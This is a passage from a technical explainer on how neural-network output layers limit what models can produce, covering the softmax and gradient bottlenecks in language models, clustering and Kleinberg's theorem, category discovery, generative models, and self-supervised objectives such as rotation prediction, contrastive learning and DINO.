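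Izzo concludes that the high-rank hypothesis fails on his sample, but he cautions that a larger sample might not fit as well, since the models made about 300 billion predictions in training. Some of the good fit may also come from strings with only one recorded continuation, which even two features can represent. His result is compatible with the theorem, because a full-rank table, which no narrow layer can reproduce exactly, can still be very close to a low-rank one.

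Small distortions can matter when a program writes text by drawing tokens at random. Such programs usually discard tokens whose probability falls below a threshold. If the bottleneck gives a poor token a higher probability than a good one, no threshold will remove the poor token and keep the good one. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) uses the last layer's weights to work out which tokens' probabilities may contain such errors, so that a program can keep the good token without the risk of drawing the poor one.

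### The gradient bottleneck

Training may not find weights that give the right answers, even when such weights exist. Godey and Artzi argue that a narrow last layer harms learning more than it limits what a network can express.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, p − y, contains V numbers. To adjust the encoder, training needs the gradient with respect to the features, which has only D:

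∂L/∂h = Σ (pₖ − yₖ)wₖ

where wₖ holds the weights of class k. Take the four weights on the circle, equal shares of 0.25 and a picture labelled "cat". The logit gradient is (−0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which calls for raising "cat" and lowering the other three equally. The formula turns this into (−1, 0). Moving the features against it raises "cat" and lowers "truck" but leaves "dog" and "aeroplane" where they were. The part of the logit gradient that never reaches the encoder has a length of 0.5, against 0.87 for the whole, so 58% of the norm is lost.

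Godey and Artzi prove that some of the gradient is inevitably lost at the last layer. One small training step can change the table of logits only by a matrix of rank 2D or less, because the changes in the last layer's weights and in the features each contribute a rank of at most D. The ideal change has a rank close to V if many tokens are the only recorded continuation of some context, as "earth" might be after "down-to-". The proof doesn't give the size of the loss, so they measured it in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, and found that between 95% and 99% of the gradient's norm disappeared.

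The lost and surviving parts of the gradient are at right angles, so their lengths don't add up to 100%. When 95% of the norm is lost, the surviving part has 31% of the original length, and when 99% is lost, it has 14%. This agrees with the paper's other measurement, a cosine similarity of mostly 0.1 to 0.3 between the surviving part and the whole. In Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the surviving gradient still pushed the correct token in the right direction, but much more weakly, and more of the remaining signal went to unlikely tokens as noise.

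To see whether this slows training, Godey and Artzi trained eight language models of about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. The models had the same encoder with 4,096 features and the same vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. They differed only in the last layer, which Godey and Artzi built from two smaller matrices that squeezed the features through D dimensions. The table gives the final results on six multiple-choice tests and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

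| D | Average accuracy, six tests (%) | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42.0 | 406.6 |
| 64 | 45.2 | 129.7 |
| 128 | 46.3 | 73.2 |
| 256 | 49.1 | 47.9 |
| 512 | 49.2 | 43.3 |
| 1,024 | 50.4 | 38.1 |
| 2,048 | 50.5 | 37.6 |
| 4,096 | 50.8 | 37.3 |

The widest model reached the narrowest model's final loss after only 700 million tokens, about one sixteenth of the training. Most of the benefit came from increasing D up to 1,024, and the last doubling added 0.3 points of accuracy. These runs can't show which kind of limit was responsible, because a smaller D restricts both the probabilities a model can express and the gradient its encoder receives.

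The repeated-symbol experiment comes closer to separating them. Godey and Artzi invented a language in which every text is one symbol repeated, so a model only has to repeat what it has just read. By the circle argument, two features are enough to express this. They trained models with 576 features on 41 million tokens, with vocabularies ranging from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Learning became harder as the vocabulary grew, and with the largest vocabularies, training did not converge properly at any learning rate they tried. A model with 131,072 symbols might repeat a symbol a few times and then drift to others.

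Scarce data may partly explain the failure. With texts of 64 tokens, each of the 131,072 symbols appears about 300 times but in only about five different texts. However, Godey and Artzi found much the same difficulty when the model used one table of vectors both to read symbols and to score them. Such a model could solve the task by passing each symbol's vector through unchanged, and it could learn this single rule from any of the symbols. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a network can fail to learn something it could easily express, but it doesn't show how much of the failure comes from the gradient.

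It is also unclear how much of the lost gradient would be useful in ordinary training. Godey and Artzi compared a small step in the features with a step of the same size made directly in the logits, and the logit step lowered the loss far more. But a logit step corrects only the predictions in that batch and does not train the encoder to handle other text.

### Other output layers

Researchers have mostly tried to raise the rank of the probabilities. Besides using the mixture of softmaxes, they have changed the function that turns logits into probabilities. *Sigsoftmax* (Kanai, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2018) multiplies each exponential by the sigmoid of the same logit. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (Ganea, Gelly and colleagues, 2019) applies a learned increasing function to every logit.

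None of these methods makes an unreachable class reachable if the last layer's weights stay the same. An increasing function preserves the order of the logits, so the same class comes first. In a mixture of softmaxes over the weights from the first aeroplane example, each component gives "aeroplane" a probability no greater than half that of "cat" plus a quarter that of "dog" plus a quarter that of "truck". Averaging the components preserves this inequality, so "aeroplane" still can't come first.

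A mixture over two different tables could do it, because a class that lies inside the hull in one table may lie outside it in the other. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Onóna*, propose a layer of this kind. Many language models use the same table to read tokens and to score them. Onóna has two tables, reads tokens with their average, scores the vocabulary with each, and mixes the two sets of probabilities. Luo and colleagues compared it with older designs in language models of 142 million parameters or slightly more:

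| Output layer | Parameters (millions) | Validation loss | LAMBADA perplexity | Training speed (thousand tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared table, softmax | 142 | 2.807 | 66.0 | 614 |
| Separate scoring table, softmax | 181 | 2.813 | 71.5 | 616 |
| Mixture of two softmaxes | 144 | 2.824 | 53.3 | 451 |
| Sigsoftmax | 142 | 2.799 | 62.5 | 606 |
| Mixture of two sigsoftmaxes | 144 | 2.797 | 46.5 | 428 |
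| Onóna | 181 | 2.787 | 58.4 | 422 |

The differences in loss are small. Onóna's loss was 0.020 lower than the ordinary softmax's, which amounts to 2% lower perplexity. This result comes from one training run per design, and Onóna reduces training speed by almost a third. The mixture of softmaxes, which did well in 2017, had the highest loss here, although it predicted the last words of LAMBADA passages better than the ordinary softmax. In further tests with models of up to a billion parameters, Onóna lowered the loss in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was a billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

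According to Godey and Artzi, no layer that computes the logits from D features can remove the gradient bottleneck, whatever function it uses, because the gradient must pass back through the same D numbers. They tried three remedies that keep the usual last layer, such as pushing its weights towards right angles with one another, and all three slowed training.

Their next proposal, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026), adds a second output layer that gives the gradient another route. This layer scores the earlier positions in the text instead of the vocabulary, and the model can copy the token at one of them. A text has far fewer positions than a vocabulary has tokens, so this layer compresses the gradient less and keeps up to 85% of its norm near the beginning of a text. With it, models of 135 million parameters solved the repeated-symbol task at every vocabulary size up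 to about 512,000, where the ordinary model reached only 34% accuracy.

On ordinary text, models of 1.7 billion parameters with the copying layer reached the final loss of their standard counterparts 1.25 to 2 times faster. Two controls suggest that the gradient contributes to this speedup. When Godey and Artzi stopped the copying layer from sending gradients to the encoder, most of the benefit disappeared. The layer also brought no improvement in models that read and write single bytes, which have more features than the 257 possible outputs and so have no bottleneck. The copying layer provides its direct route only for tokens that have already appeared in the text.

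*MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) replaces the single long list of scores with several shorter ones. It gives every token a code of three or four numbers, which the model predicts one after another, each from a list of 10,240 or 16,384. Four numbers from lists of 16,384 allow about 72 quadrillion codes. The three-number version did better than standard models with the same number of parameters on eight of ten tests at 1 billion parameters, but on only five of ten at 100 million.

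Codes also let the list of tokens grow without a larger last layer. Xue and colleagues enlarged a trained model's vocabulary from 32,000 to 48,000 tokens without adding any weights, by assigning unused codes to Arabic, Chinese and Hindi tokens. They then trained the model further on text in those languages, because assigning a code to a token doesn't teach the model when to use it.

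## Clustering and generative models: outputs without labels

Every output layer described so far scores a list of classes or tokens that existed before training. Without labels, the set of possible answers has to be determined in another way. In clustering, it usually depends on the number of groups, which a person or a separate program chooses. In a generative model, it depends on the format of the data and the function that produces the data.

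### k-means on four points

The best-known clustering method is k-means, which divides a collection into k groups. In *Some Methods for Classification and Analysis of Multivariate Observations* (1967), MacQueen wrote that these groups tend to have low variance. The version most people use today starts with k centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the mean of its points. It repeats the last two steps until no point changes cluster.

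k-means can divide the points 1, 2, 10 and 11 into two clusters (k = 2), starting with centres at 1 and 2. The first step puts 1 in cluster 1 and the other three points in cluster 2, so the centres move to 1 and 7.67. The point at 2 is now closer to the centre at 1 and switches clusters, which moves the centres to 1.5 and 10.5. After that nothing changes. Every point is 0.5 from its centre, so the sum of squared distances, which k-means is designed to minimise, is 1.

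The finished clustering can also assign new points. Any point below 6, the midpoint between the centres, goes to cluster 1, and any point above 6 goes to cluster 2. A point at 100 therefore goes to cluster 2, although it is 89.5 away from that cluster's centre. Even without labels, the only possible outputs are the two clusters.

Assigning a point to its nearest cluster centre is exactly equivalent to classifying it by its largest logit. The squared distance from x to a centre c is x² − 2cx + c². The term x² is the same for every cluster, so the nearest centre is the one with the largest value of 2cx − c², which is a logit with weight 2c and constant −c². For the two centres, these logits are 3x − 2.25 and 21x − 110.25. At x = 100 they are 297.75 and 1,989.75, so the argmax picks cluster 2. The logits omit x², the term that would have grown with the point's distance from everything in the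 training data.

Some clustering methods return a share for each cluster instead of a single number. A Gaussian mixture treats each cluster as a bell curve, and its shares for each point add up to 1. With two equally common clusters, the same centres as before and a variance of 1, the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares is 36 for the training point at 10 and 846 for the new point at 100. The nearer cluster therefore gets a larger share of the new point than of the training point, even though the new point fits neither cluster.

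With k = 3, the clustering {1}, {2}, {10, 11} is as good as {1, 2}, {10}, {11}. Both have a sum of squared distances of 0.5, and the starting centres determine which one k-means finds. The point at 100 is assigned to {10, 11} in the first clustering and to {11} in the second. Increasing k adds a possible answer, but none of the new centres lies near 100, because centres form only where there are training points.

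If the training data had included 100, the best clustering for k = 3 would have been {1, 2}, {10, 11} and {100}. For k = 2, it would have been {1, 2, 10, 11} and {100}, so the additional point would have changed the contents of both clusters but not their number.

### Matching clusters to names

If we swap the starting centres, clustering produces the same groups with their numbers swapped, so a cluster number means nothing until someone matches it to a name.

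Researchers who report an accuracy usually let a program do the matching, using true labels that the clustering method did not see. The program tries to find the one-to-one matching between clusters and classes that makes the most photographs correct:

ACC = max over p of (1/M) Σ 1{yᵢ = p(ŷᵢ)}

Here M is the number of photographs, yᵢ is the true class of photograph i, ŷᵢ is its cluster, and p is a matching. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best p without trying every matching. *Generalized Category Discovery* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with true classes 1, 1, 2, 2 and clusters 2, 2, 1, 1. The accuracy is 100%, because the groups are right and only their numbers differ.

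This accuracy measures how well someone who already knew the answers could name the clusters. It is also generous, because it uses the better of the possible matchings. With two clusters and two classes, each photograph is correct under exactly one matching, so the score is never below 50%.

Results for individual classes depend on when the matching happens. Suppose a method divides 100 dogs and 100 cats like this:

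| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 80 | 20 |
| Cats | 70 | 30 |

The best single matching names cluster 1 "dog" and cluster 2 "cat". It gets 80% of the dogs and 30% of the cats right, or 55% overall. If we match the dogs and the cats separately, both can be matched to cluster 1, and the accuracies become 80% and 70%. Vaze and colleagues found that public code for earlier work on discovering new classes matched familiar and new classes separately. They consider this overly optimistic and instead match once across all classes.

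### What Kleinberg's theorem rules out

The number of clusters, k, determines how many answers there are. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, Kleinberg (2002) proved that no method can determine k from the data while satisfying three simple requirements. The theorem applies to functions that take only the distances between points and return a partition, which is a division of the points into clusters.

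- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number does not change the partition.
- Richness: for every possible partition, there are some distances for which the function returns it.
- Consistency: if the distances within the returned clusters shrink or stay the same, and the distances between clusters grow or stay the same, the function still returns the same partition.

The proof of the contradiction is short. Richness guarantees that there are distances d for which every point is its own cluster, and distances d′ for which all the points form one cluster. If we multiply d′ by a number large enough to make every distance greater than in d, scale invariance means the function still returns one cluster. But compared with d, the new distances only move clusters further apart, so consistency requires the function to return each point as its own cluster, which contradicts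 the previous result. With four or more points, excluding these two extreme partitions doesn't help, because a similar argument works for any two partitions when one is a finer division of the other.

Ackerman and Ben-David (2008) point out in *Measures of Clustering Quality* that any two of the requirements are compatible. Single linkage illustrates this. It starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest gap between them. All three stopping rules in the table return {1, 2} and {10, 11} for the four points above, but each fails a different requirement.

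| Stop merging when | Property it lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters remain | Richness | It never returns three clusters |
| The smallest gap is more than 3 | Scale invariance | In smaller units the points are 10, 20, 100 and 110, and it returns four clusters |
| The smallest gap is more than a quarter of the largest distance | Consistency | It separates 1, 5 and 11, but merges 1 and 5 if 11 moves to 31 |

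Ackerman and Ben-David attribute the theorem largely to Kleinberg's formalism and reject the common reading that clustering cannot be defined. They accept that pulling clusters tighter should not make a partition worse, but the consistency requirement also forbids any other partition from becoming better than it. If six clusters move so that they form three tight pairs, three clusters may well become the better description. They therefore apply the requirements to a score for partitions instead of to the function that chooses one, which removes the contradiction.

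It also disappears if the user supplies k, the number of clusters. Bosagh Zadeh and Ben-David (2012) prove in *A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering* that single linkage is then scale-invariant and consistent and can return every partition into k clusters. They note that most popular algorithms, including k-means, take k as an input.

Another approach is to add a rule for choosing k. In *Clustering Redemption*, Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2018) use a version of the elbow method, which picks the k that reduces the clustering objective by the largest factor compared with k − 1. For the four points, the objective is the sum of squared distances, which is 82 with one cluster, 1 with two and 0.5 with three. The factors are 82 and 2, so the rule picks k = 2. Cohen-Addad and colleagues then require consistency only when the chosen k stays the same. Single linkage satisfies this weaker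 requirement on all data. k-means satisfies it when the clusters have similar sizes and every point is more than 5.3 times as far from other centres as from its own. However, k-means can violate Kleinberg's original version even on very well-separated clusters. *Wide Gaps and Clustering Axioms* (2023) describes a version of k-means that satisfies all three original requirements if the gaps between clusters are very large.

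A clustering method can also return a tree of nested clusters instead of a single partition, so that a cluster and its two halves can both appear. In *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) prove that uncountably many functions of this kind satisfy versions of all three requirements. These functions agree on sufficiently well-separated clusters but can disagree on the rest. A user who needs one label per photograph must still decide where to cut the tree.

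The theorem means that distances alone don't determine how finely to divide a collection, so any program that automatically picks k, the number of clusters, applies a preference that somebody built into it. This doesn't make clusterings arbitrary or useless.

### Finding new classes among unlabelled photographs

A partly labelled collection can supply that preference. In generalised category discovery, a task that Vaze and colleagues defined, some photographs have labels, and the method has to sort all the rest, which may show either labelled classes or new ones. Given labelled photographs of cats, dogs and trucks, and unlabelled ones that include aeroplanes, it should put the aeroplanes in their own group.

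Vaze and colleagues dropped the classifier's last layer and clustered the features instead. They started with an image encoder pretrained without labels, then trained its final block to give similar features to two altered copies of the same photograph and to photographs with the same label. They then ran a version of k-means that kept every labelled photograph in the cluster for its class. The centre for each labelled class started at the mean of its photographs' features, and the remaining centres started among the unlabelled photographs.

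The comparison method is an adapted version of UNO, an earlier method for discovering classes. UNO trains a last layer with an output for every class, partly on the network's own predictions. The table gives percentage accuracy on the unlabelled photographs when the true number of classes is supplied. CUB covers bird species and Herbarium19 covers plant species.

| Collection | Classes, total (labelled) | Clustering, labelled classes | Clustering, new classes | UNO+, labelled classes | UNO+, new classes |
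|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 (5) | 97.9 | 88.2 | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 (80) | 76.2 | 66.5 | 80.6 | 47.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 (50) | 89.8 | 66.3 | 95.0 | 57.9 |
| CUB | 200 (100) | 56.6 | 48.7 | 49.0 | 28.1 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 (98) | 57.6 | 29.9 | 70.5 | 18.6 |
| Herbarium19 | 683 (341) | 51.0 | 27.0 | 53.7 | 14.7 |

The trained last layer did better on labelled classes in five of the six collections, but clustering did better on new classes in all six. Vaze and colleagues conclude that last layers overfit to the classes with labels. Results also depend heavily on the features. Plain k-means on the unadjusted encoder's features reached 12.8% on all the unlabelled cars, compared with 39.0% for the full method.

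These accuracies depend on the matching described above, which can hide errors about which output stands for which class. *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) points out that labels tie the outputs for old classes to their names, while the outputs for new classes remain interchangeable. Suppose labelled dogs tie output 1 to "dog", but the model then puts every unlabelled dog in output 2 and every cat in output 1. If the matching can rename every output, the accuracy is 100%, as in Vaze and colleagues' small example, although a user who reads output 1 as "dog" would be wrong about every picture.

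To estimate the number of classes, Vaze and colleagues ran k-means on the whole collection with values of k between the number of labelled classes and 1,000, and kept the value that gave the highest accuracy on the labelled photographs. The estimates were 9 for CIFAR-10, 100 for CIFAR-100 and 109 for ImageNet-100. For the more specialised collections, they estimated 231 bird classes instead of 200, 230 car classes instead of 196 and 520 plant classes instead of 683, an average error of 18.9%.

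This procedure assumes that the new classes are about as broad as the labelled ones. Vaze and colleagues accept this, saying that the same cars could be sorted by manufacturer, model or variant, and that the labels, not the images, determine which is right. In Kleinberg's terms, the labelled photographs provide information that the distances lack.

Most later work still supplies the true number of classes. *Parametric Information Maximization for Generalized Category Discovery* (2022) explicitly assumes that this number is known, *SEAL* (2025) attributes the assumption to most of the literature, and *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* (October 2026) still calls it common practice. *SEAL* also tests its method with an estimated number, and the method still outperforms its competitors.

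Other researchers estimate the number of categories during training. Zhao, Wen and Han (2023), in *Learning Semi-supervised Gaussian Mixture Models for Generalized Category Discovery*, split clusters that look too loose and merge ones that are too close together. *Consistent Supervised-Unsupervised Alignment for Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) makes a new estimate every five passes through the data and keeps the largest. The direction of the error varies. Vaze and colleagues overestimated the number of bird and car categories, while *Video-based Generalized Category Discovery via Memory-Guided Consistency-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports estimates that were generally too low on three of four video collections.

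*Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) tests a method that receives new classes in successive rounds. Its overall accuracy was about 5.66 points lower on average when it had to estimate the number of new classes than when it was given the number. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with estimated numbers fell from 91.7% before the first round to 73.1% after the fifth, when accuracy on the newest classes was 56.8%.

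Even a perfect estimate produces a list of fixed length. Once the clustering is finished, a photograph of a ship goes to the nearest existing centre, just as the point at 100 did. Vaze and colleagues acknowledge that users would have to retrain their model from scratch as new data arrived.

### Models whose outputs are data

An autoencoder outputs a reconstruction of its input instead of choosing from a list of named or numbered answers. Its encoder compresses a photograph into a short latent vector, and its decoder turns that vector back into a photograph. Training reduces the difference between the two photographs, so the target is the input itself. After training, people can use the decoder alone to produce pictures.

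The decoder's last layer fixes the output's format. If it returns 150,528 numbers for a colour picture 224 pixels wide and high, the model cannot produce a larger picture or a sentence.

The latent vector imposes a tighter limit. If pictures have two pixels, the latent vector is a single number z, and the decoder returns (z, z), then every output has two equally bright pixels. The closest possible output to the picture (1, 0) is (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5, whatever the encoder. In general, a linear decoder with d latent numbers can only produce outputs in a flat d-dimensional slice of the space of pictures, for the same reason that D features limit the rank of a classifier's logits.

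A non-linear decoder can bend that slice. The decoder (z, z²), for example, traces a curve instead of a line, and a curve with enough turns could pass close to every two-pixel picture. How closely a decoder can approximate a picture therefore depends on the latent dimension, on how complicated a function its weights can represent, and on the values training gives those weights.

A decoder without randomness returns one picture per latent vector, so the number of possible vectors limits how many pictures it can produce, however nonlinear it is. If a latent vector has 512 numbers of 32 bits each, there are at most 2^16,384 different vectors. A picture with 50,176 pixels and 8 bits for each of three colours per pixel can take 2^1,204,224 different forms, so the decoder can produce at most one in 2^1,187,840 of them. This limit is less severe than it sounds, because nearly all possible pictures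 look like television static. The count doesn't show whether the decoder can produce a convincing aeroplane.

Suppose a developer trains an autoencoder on images of cats, dogs and trucks and then gives it an image of an aeroplane. If the decoder has learned to produce only those three subjects, it may output a blurred truck. If it has learned to produce edges and smooth surfaces in any arrangement, it may reproduce the aeroplane well. Vaze and colleagues mention several methods that treat a large reconstruction error as a sign of an unlisted class. These methods would detect the aeroplane only in the first case.

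### Possible pictures and probable pictures

A simple generator draws its latent vector at random, usually from a normal distribution, and decodes it. The decoder determines which pictures are possible, and the distribution of latent vectors determines how often each kind appears.

A generator may be able to draw things that rarely appear in its samples. Suppose a decoder draws an aeroplane when, and only when, the first latent number is greater than 4. If that number is sampled from a standard normal distribution, it exceeds 4 about once in 31,600 samples, so a user who generates a thousand pictures has about a 3% chance of seeing an aeroplane. Setting the number to 5 by hand produces one immediately. Finding no aeroplanes among a generator's samples is therefore weak evidence that it can't draw them.

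Some models define a probability for every picture by adding random noise to each pixel of the decoder's output, as variational autoencoders often do. If normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to both pixels of the earlier decoder (z, z), the picture (1, 0) becomes possible, but its probability density is e⁻²⁵ times that of (0.5, 0.5), or about 14 trillionths. The output space then contains every picture, but most are so improbable that nobody will ever see them. Many programs also leave out the noise when they display a result, which again limits the output to pictures the decoder can produce by itself.

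Diffusion models produce a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. When the noise has as many numbers as the picture, the number of dimensions doesn't restrict the output, which depends almost entirely on what training made likely. Latent diffusion models save computation by removing noise from a compressed version of the picture and then passing the result to a decoder, so the decoder again limits which pictures they can produce.

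Training a model to give its examples a high density resembles training with a softmax, because the density over all pictures must also add up to one, so raising it for pictures of cats, dogs and trucks lowers it for others. Unlike a softmax, a density model can give a picture of an aeroplane a very low value without giving any other picture a high one. Some methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs rely on this.

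A generated picture also has no label. If the generator produces a picture of an aeroplane, a person or a separate classifier has to recognise it as one. Developers who want to choose the subject often train a generator that takes a label as input along with the random vector. Such a generator usually stores one vector of weights for each label in its training set. If the labels were "cat", "dog" and "truck", there is no vector for "aeroplane", so the user can't request an aeroplane by label even if the generator could produce a picture of one.

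## Self-supervised learning: targets taken from the data

In self-supervised learning, a program computes the target from the data. The target is often one of several possible answers, so the network trains like a classifier, with a softmax and the cross-entropy loss. The possible answers might be four rotation angles, the other photographs in a batch, or thousands of unnamed output units. After training, developers usually discard the layers that produced these answers and keep the encoder for its features.

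### Predicting a rotation

Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, trained networks to recognise how far a program had turned a photograph. The program makes four copies of each photograph, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The network receives one copy at a time and returns four logits, which the softmax converts into a share for each angle. The loss for a photograph is the average over its four copies:

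L = −¼ Σ log p(y | copy turned by angle y)

The program can label every copy correctly because it rotated the copies itself. The output space contains only four answers, but one of them is correct for nearly every photograph. A network trained on cats, dogs and trucks might misjudge the angle of an aeroplane, but the right angle would still be among its possible answers.

Gidaris and colleagues mention one exception, pictures that show only round objects. The four rotated copies of a picture of a plain ball look the same, so the network has to give the same probabilities for all of them. Its average loss is lowest when it assigns 0.25 to each angle, which gives a loss of log 4, or about 1.39.

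The angles themselves are of little use. Gidaris and colleagues argue that to tell that a dog is upside down, a network has to locate the dog, distinguish its head from its legs, and learn which way up dogs usually appear. They chose right-angle rotations partly because a program can produce them by flipping and transposing the grid of pixels. Enlarging or shrinking a picture, by contrast, leaves small traces that a network could detect without learning anything about dogs.

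To test the features, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 without its labels, froze the weights, and trained a small classifier on the features to name the ten classes. The classifier reached 89.1% accuracy when the network had learned to distinguish four rotations, 88.5% with eight, and 87.5% with only two (0 and 180 degrees). The number of answers in the training task therefore did not limit how many classes the features could separate.

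The features closest to the rotation output were the least useful. In a network with five blocks of layers, accuracy was 89.8% with features from the second block but 50.4% with features from the fifth. Gidaris and colleagues assume this is because the later blocks are specialised for predicting rotation.

### Finding the partner among changing candidates

In contrastive learning, a program makes two altered copies, or views, of each photograph, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. The network takes one view and has to pick out the other from several candidates, the rest of which come from other photographs.

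van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced the InfoNCE loss for this kind of task and pointed out that it is the cross-entropy of classifying the right candidate correctly. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives a widely used version:

L = −log [exp(s(u, v₀)/τ) / Σ exp(s(u, vᵢ)/τ)]

The vector u contains the features of the first view, v₀ those of its partner, and v₁ to v_K those of the wrong candidates. The sum runs over all K + 1 candidates. The function s is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. Dividing s by the temperature τ, a small positive number, gives the scaled similarities, which serve as logits.

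Suppose four candidates have scaled similarities of 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the first is the true partner. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.11. The true partner gets a probability of 7.39/12.11, or about 0.61, and the loss is −log 0.61, or about 0.49.

The gradient with respect to the scaled similarities is p − y, as usual, which here equals (−0.39, 0.22, 0.08, 0.08). Training makes the two views of the photograph more similar to each other and less similar to the other candidates, and it pushes the second candidate away most strongly. The loss counts every other photograph as a wrong answer, whatever it shows, so if the first photograph and the second candidate show two different dogs, pushing them apart makes it harder to group dogs together.

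The candidates change with every batch. In an ordinary classifier, each class has its own weights in the last layer, but here the candidates' features take the place of those weights. A candidate's position has no lasting meaning, since the third candidate may be a cat in one batch and a truck in the next. A fixed list with one class for every training photograph would be impractical, because with a million photographs and 2,048 features, the last layer alone would need about two billion weights. The MoCo method stores features from earlier images in a queue, so the candidates need not all come from the current batch. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes this queue as a dynamic dictionary.

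The choice of wrong candidates affects what the network learns. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a network on speech to pick out the features of sounds up to 120 milliseconds ahead. They then trained a linear classifier on the network's features to name 41 speech sounds. Accuracy was 65.5% when the wrong candidates came from the same speaker as the correct one, but 57.3% when they came from a mixture of speakers and never from the same recording. In the second case, the network could often find the right candidate by the voice alone, which may explain the difference.

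van den Oord and colleagues also show that log N minus the average loss, where N is the number of candidates, is a lower bound on the information that the two matched pieces of data share. With four candidates and an average loss of 0.49, they share at least 0.89 nats, or about 1.3 bits. The bound can never exceed log N, so a task with few candidates can demonstrate only a little shared information, however good the encoder is.

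### Filling in hidden patches

A masked autoencoder learns to reconstruct hidden parts of a photograph. *Masked Swingers* (Fuller, Lowe and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A program divides the photograph into square patches and hides a random selection of them, typically 75%. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, divided into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, has 196 patches of 768 numbers each, and hiding 75% leaves 49 visible.

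The encoder receives only the visible patches. The decoder receives their features and, for each of the 147 hidden patches, a placeholder vector combined with the patch's position. It returns 768 numbers for every hidden patch, and the loss compares them with the real ones:

L = (1/M) Σ ‖x̂ᵢ − x̃ᵢ‖²

The sum runs over the M hidden patches, x̂ᵢ is the prediction for patch i, and x̃ᵢ is the patch itself, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

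Predicting the values of hidden pixels is regression, so the network has no fixed list of answers. But it outputs a single value for each pixel, so it can't represent two possibilities. If a hidden pixel is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 0, which is never right. A softmax over the two values could give each a probability of 0.5.

Neighbouring patches often look alike, so a network can fill in a small gap by copying the pixels around it. Yang, Li and colleagues therefore hid larger squares, each four by four patches, when they trained their model, Pixio (*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, 2025). They also report that in an older masked autoencoder whose encoder had 32 blocks, the best features appeared as early as the 20th. They suspect its decoder was too small, so the encoder's later blocks had to help draw details.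 Like the last blocks of the rotation network, these later blocks seem to have specialised in the training task.

### Matching a teacher's output

Self-distillation trains one network, the student, to match the output of another, the teacher, which is a slowly changing average of the student itself. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, introduced a method of this kind called DINO. One training step works like this:

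1. A program cuts two large crops and several small ones from a photograph and alters their colours.
2. The student receives all the crops, and the teacher receives only the large ones.
3. Both networks return K logits for each crop, and a softmax turns these into K shares.
4. The loss compares the teacher's shares t for one crop with the student's shares s for a different crop: L = −Σ tₖ log sₖ.
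5. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss. The teacher's weights then move a small fraction of the way towards the student's, at most 0.4% per step.

This is the cross-entropy loss again, but the target is a set of shares instead of a single 1. With three output units, if the teacher gives them 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 and the student gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the loss is about 0.70. The student often gets only a small crop of the image, so it has to learn to match, for example, a dog's ear with the whole dog.

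Developers choose K before training, just as they choose the length of a label list. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) used about 256,000 units for whole pictures in a much larger model of the same family. Like cluster numbers, these units have no names, although one might respond strongly to aeroplanes.

DINOv3 also fills in hidden patches. For each one, the student learns to match the teacher's output over a separate set of about 96,000 units, so this task becomes classification too.

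### Why a network may give every input the same output

Some self-supervised networks collapse, meaning they return the same vector for every input. This output is useless, but whether training favours it depends on the task.

Collapsing doesn't help a rotation network reduce its loss, because with constant features it can't tell the four copies of a photograph apart and the loss can't fall below 1.39. If a masked autoencoder collapsed, its decoder would receive the same features for every picture and could only predict an average patch for each position. Fuller and colleagues point out that autoencoders therefore don't need comparisons between pictures to avoid collapse.

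Contrastive learning does depend on such comparisons. Without the wrong candidates, a network could make the two views of every photograph perfectly similar by returning the same vector for everything, a failure called collapse. With four candidates, identical features would give each one a probability of 0.25 and the loss would be 1.39, much higher than the 0.49 in the example above. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) explains that contrastive methods prevent collapse by making the features of unrelated examples less similar.

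Self-distillation has no wrong candidates, and its targets come from a network that changes during training. If the student and the teacher both gave the whole share to the first unit for every photograph, the loss would be zero. Caron and colleagues describe another form of collapse, in which all K units get equal shares for every photograph. With 256,000 units, the loss would then be high, about 12.5. But the student would already match the teacher exactly, so the gradient would be zero and training would not change the network.

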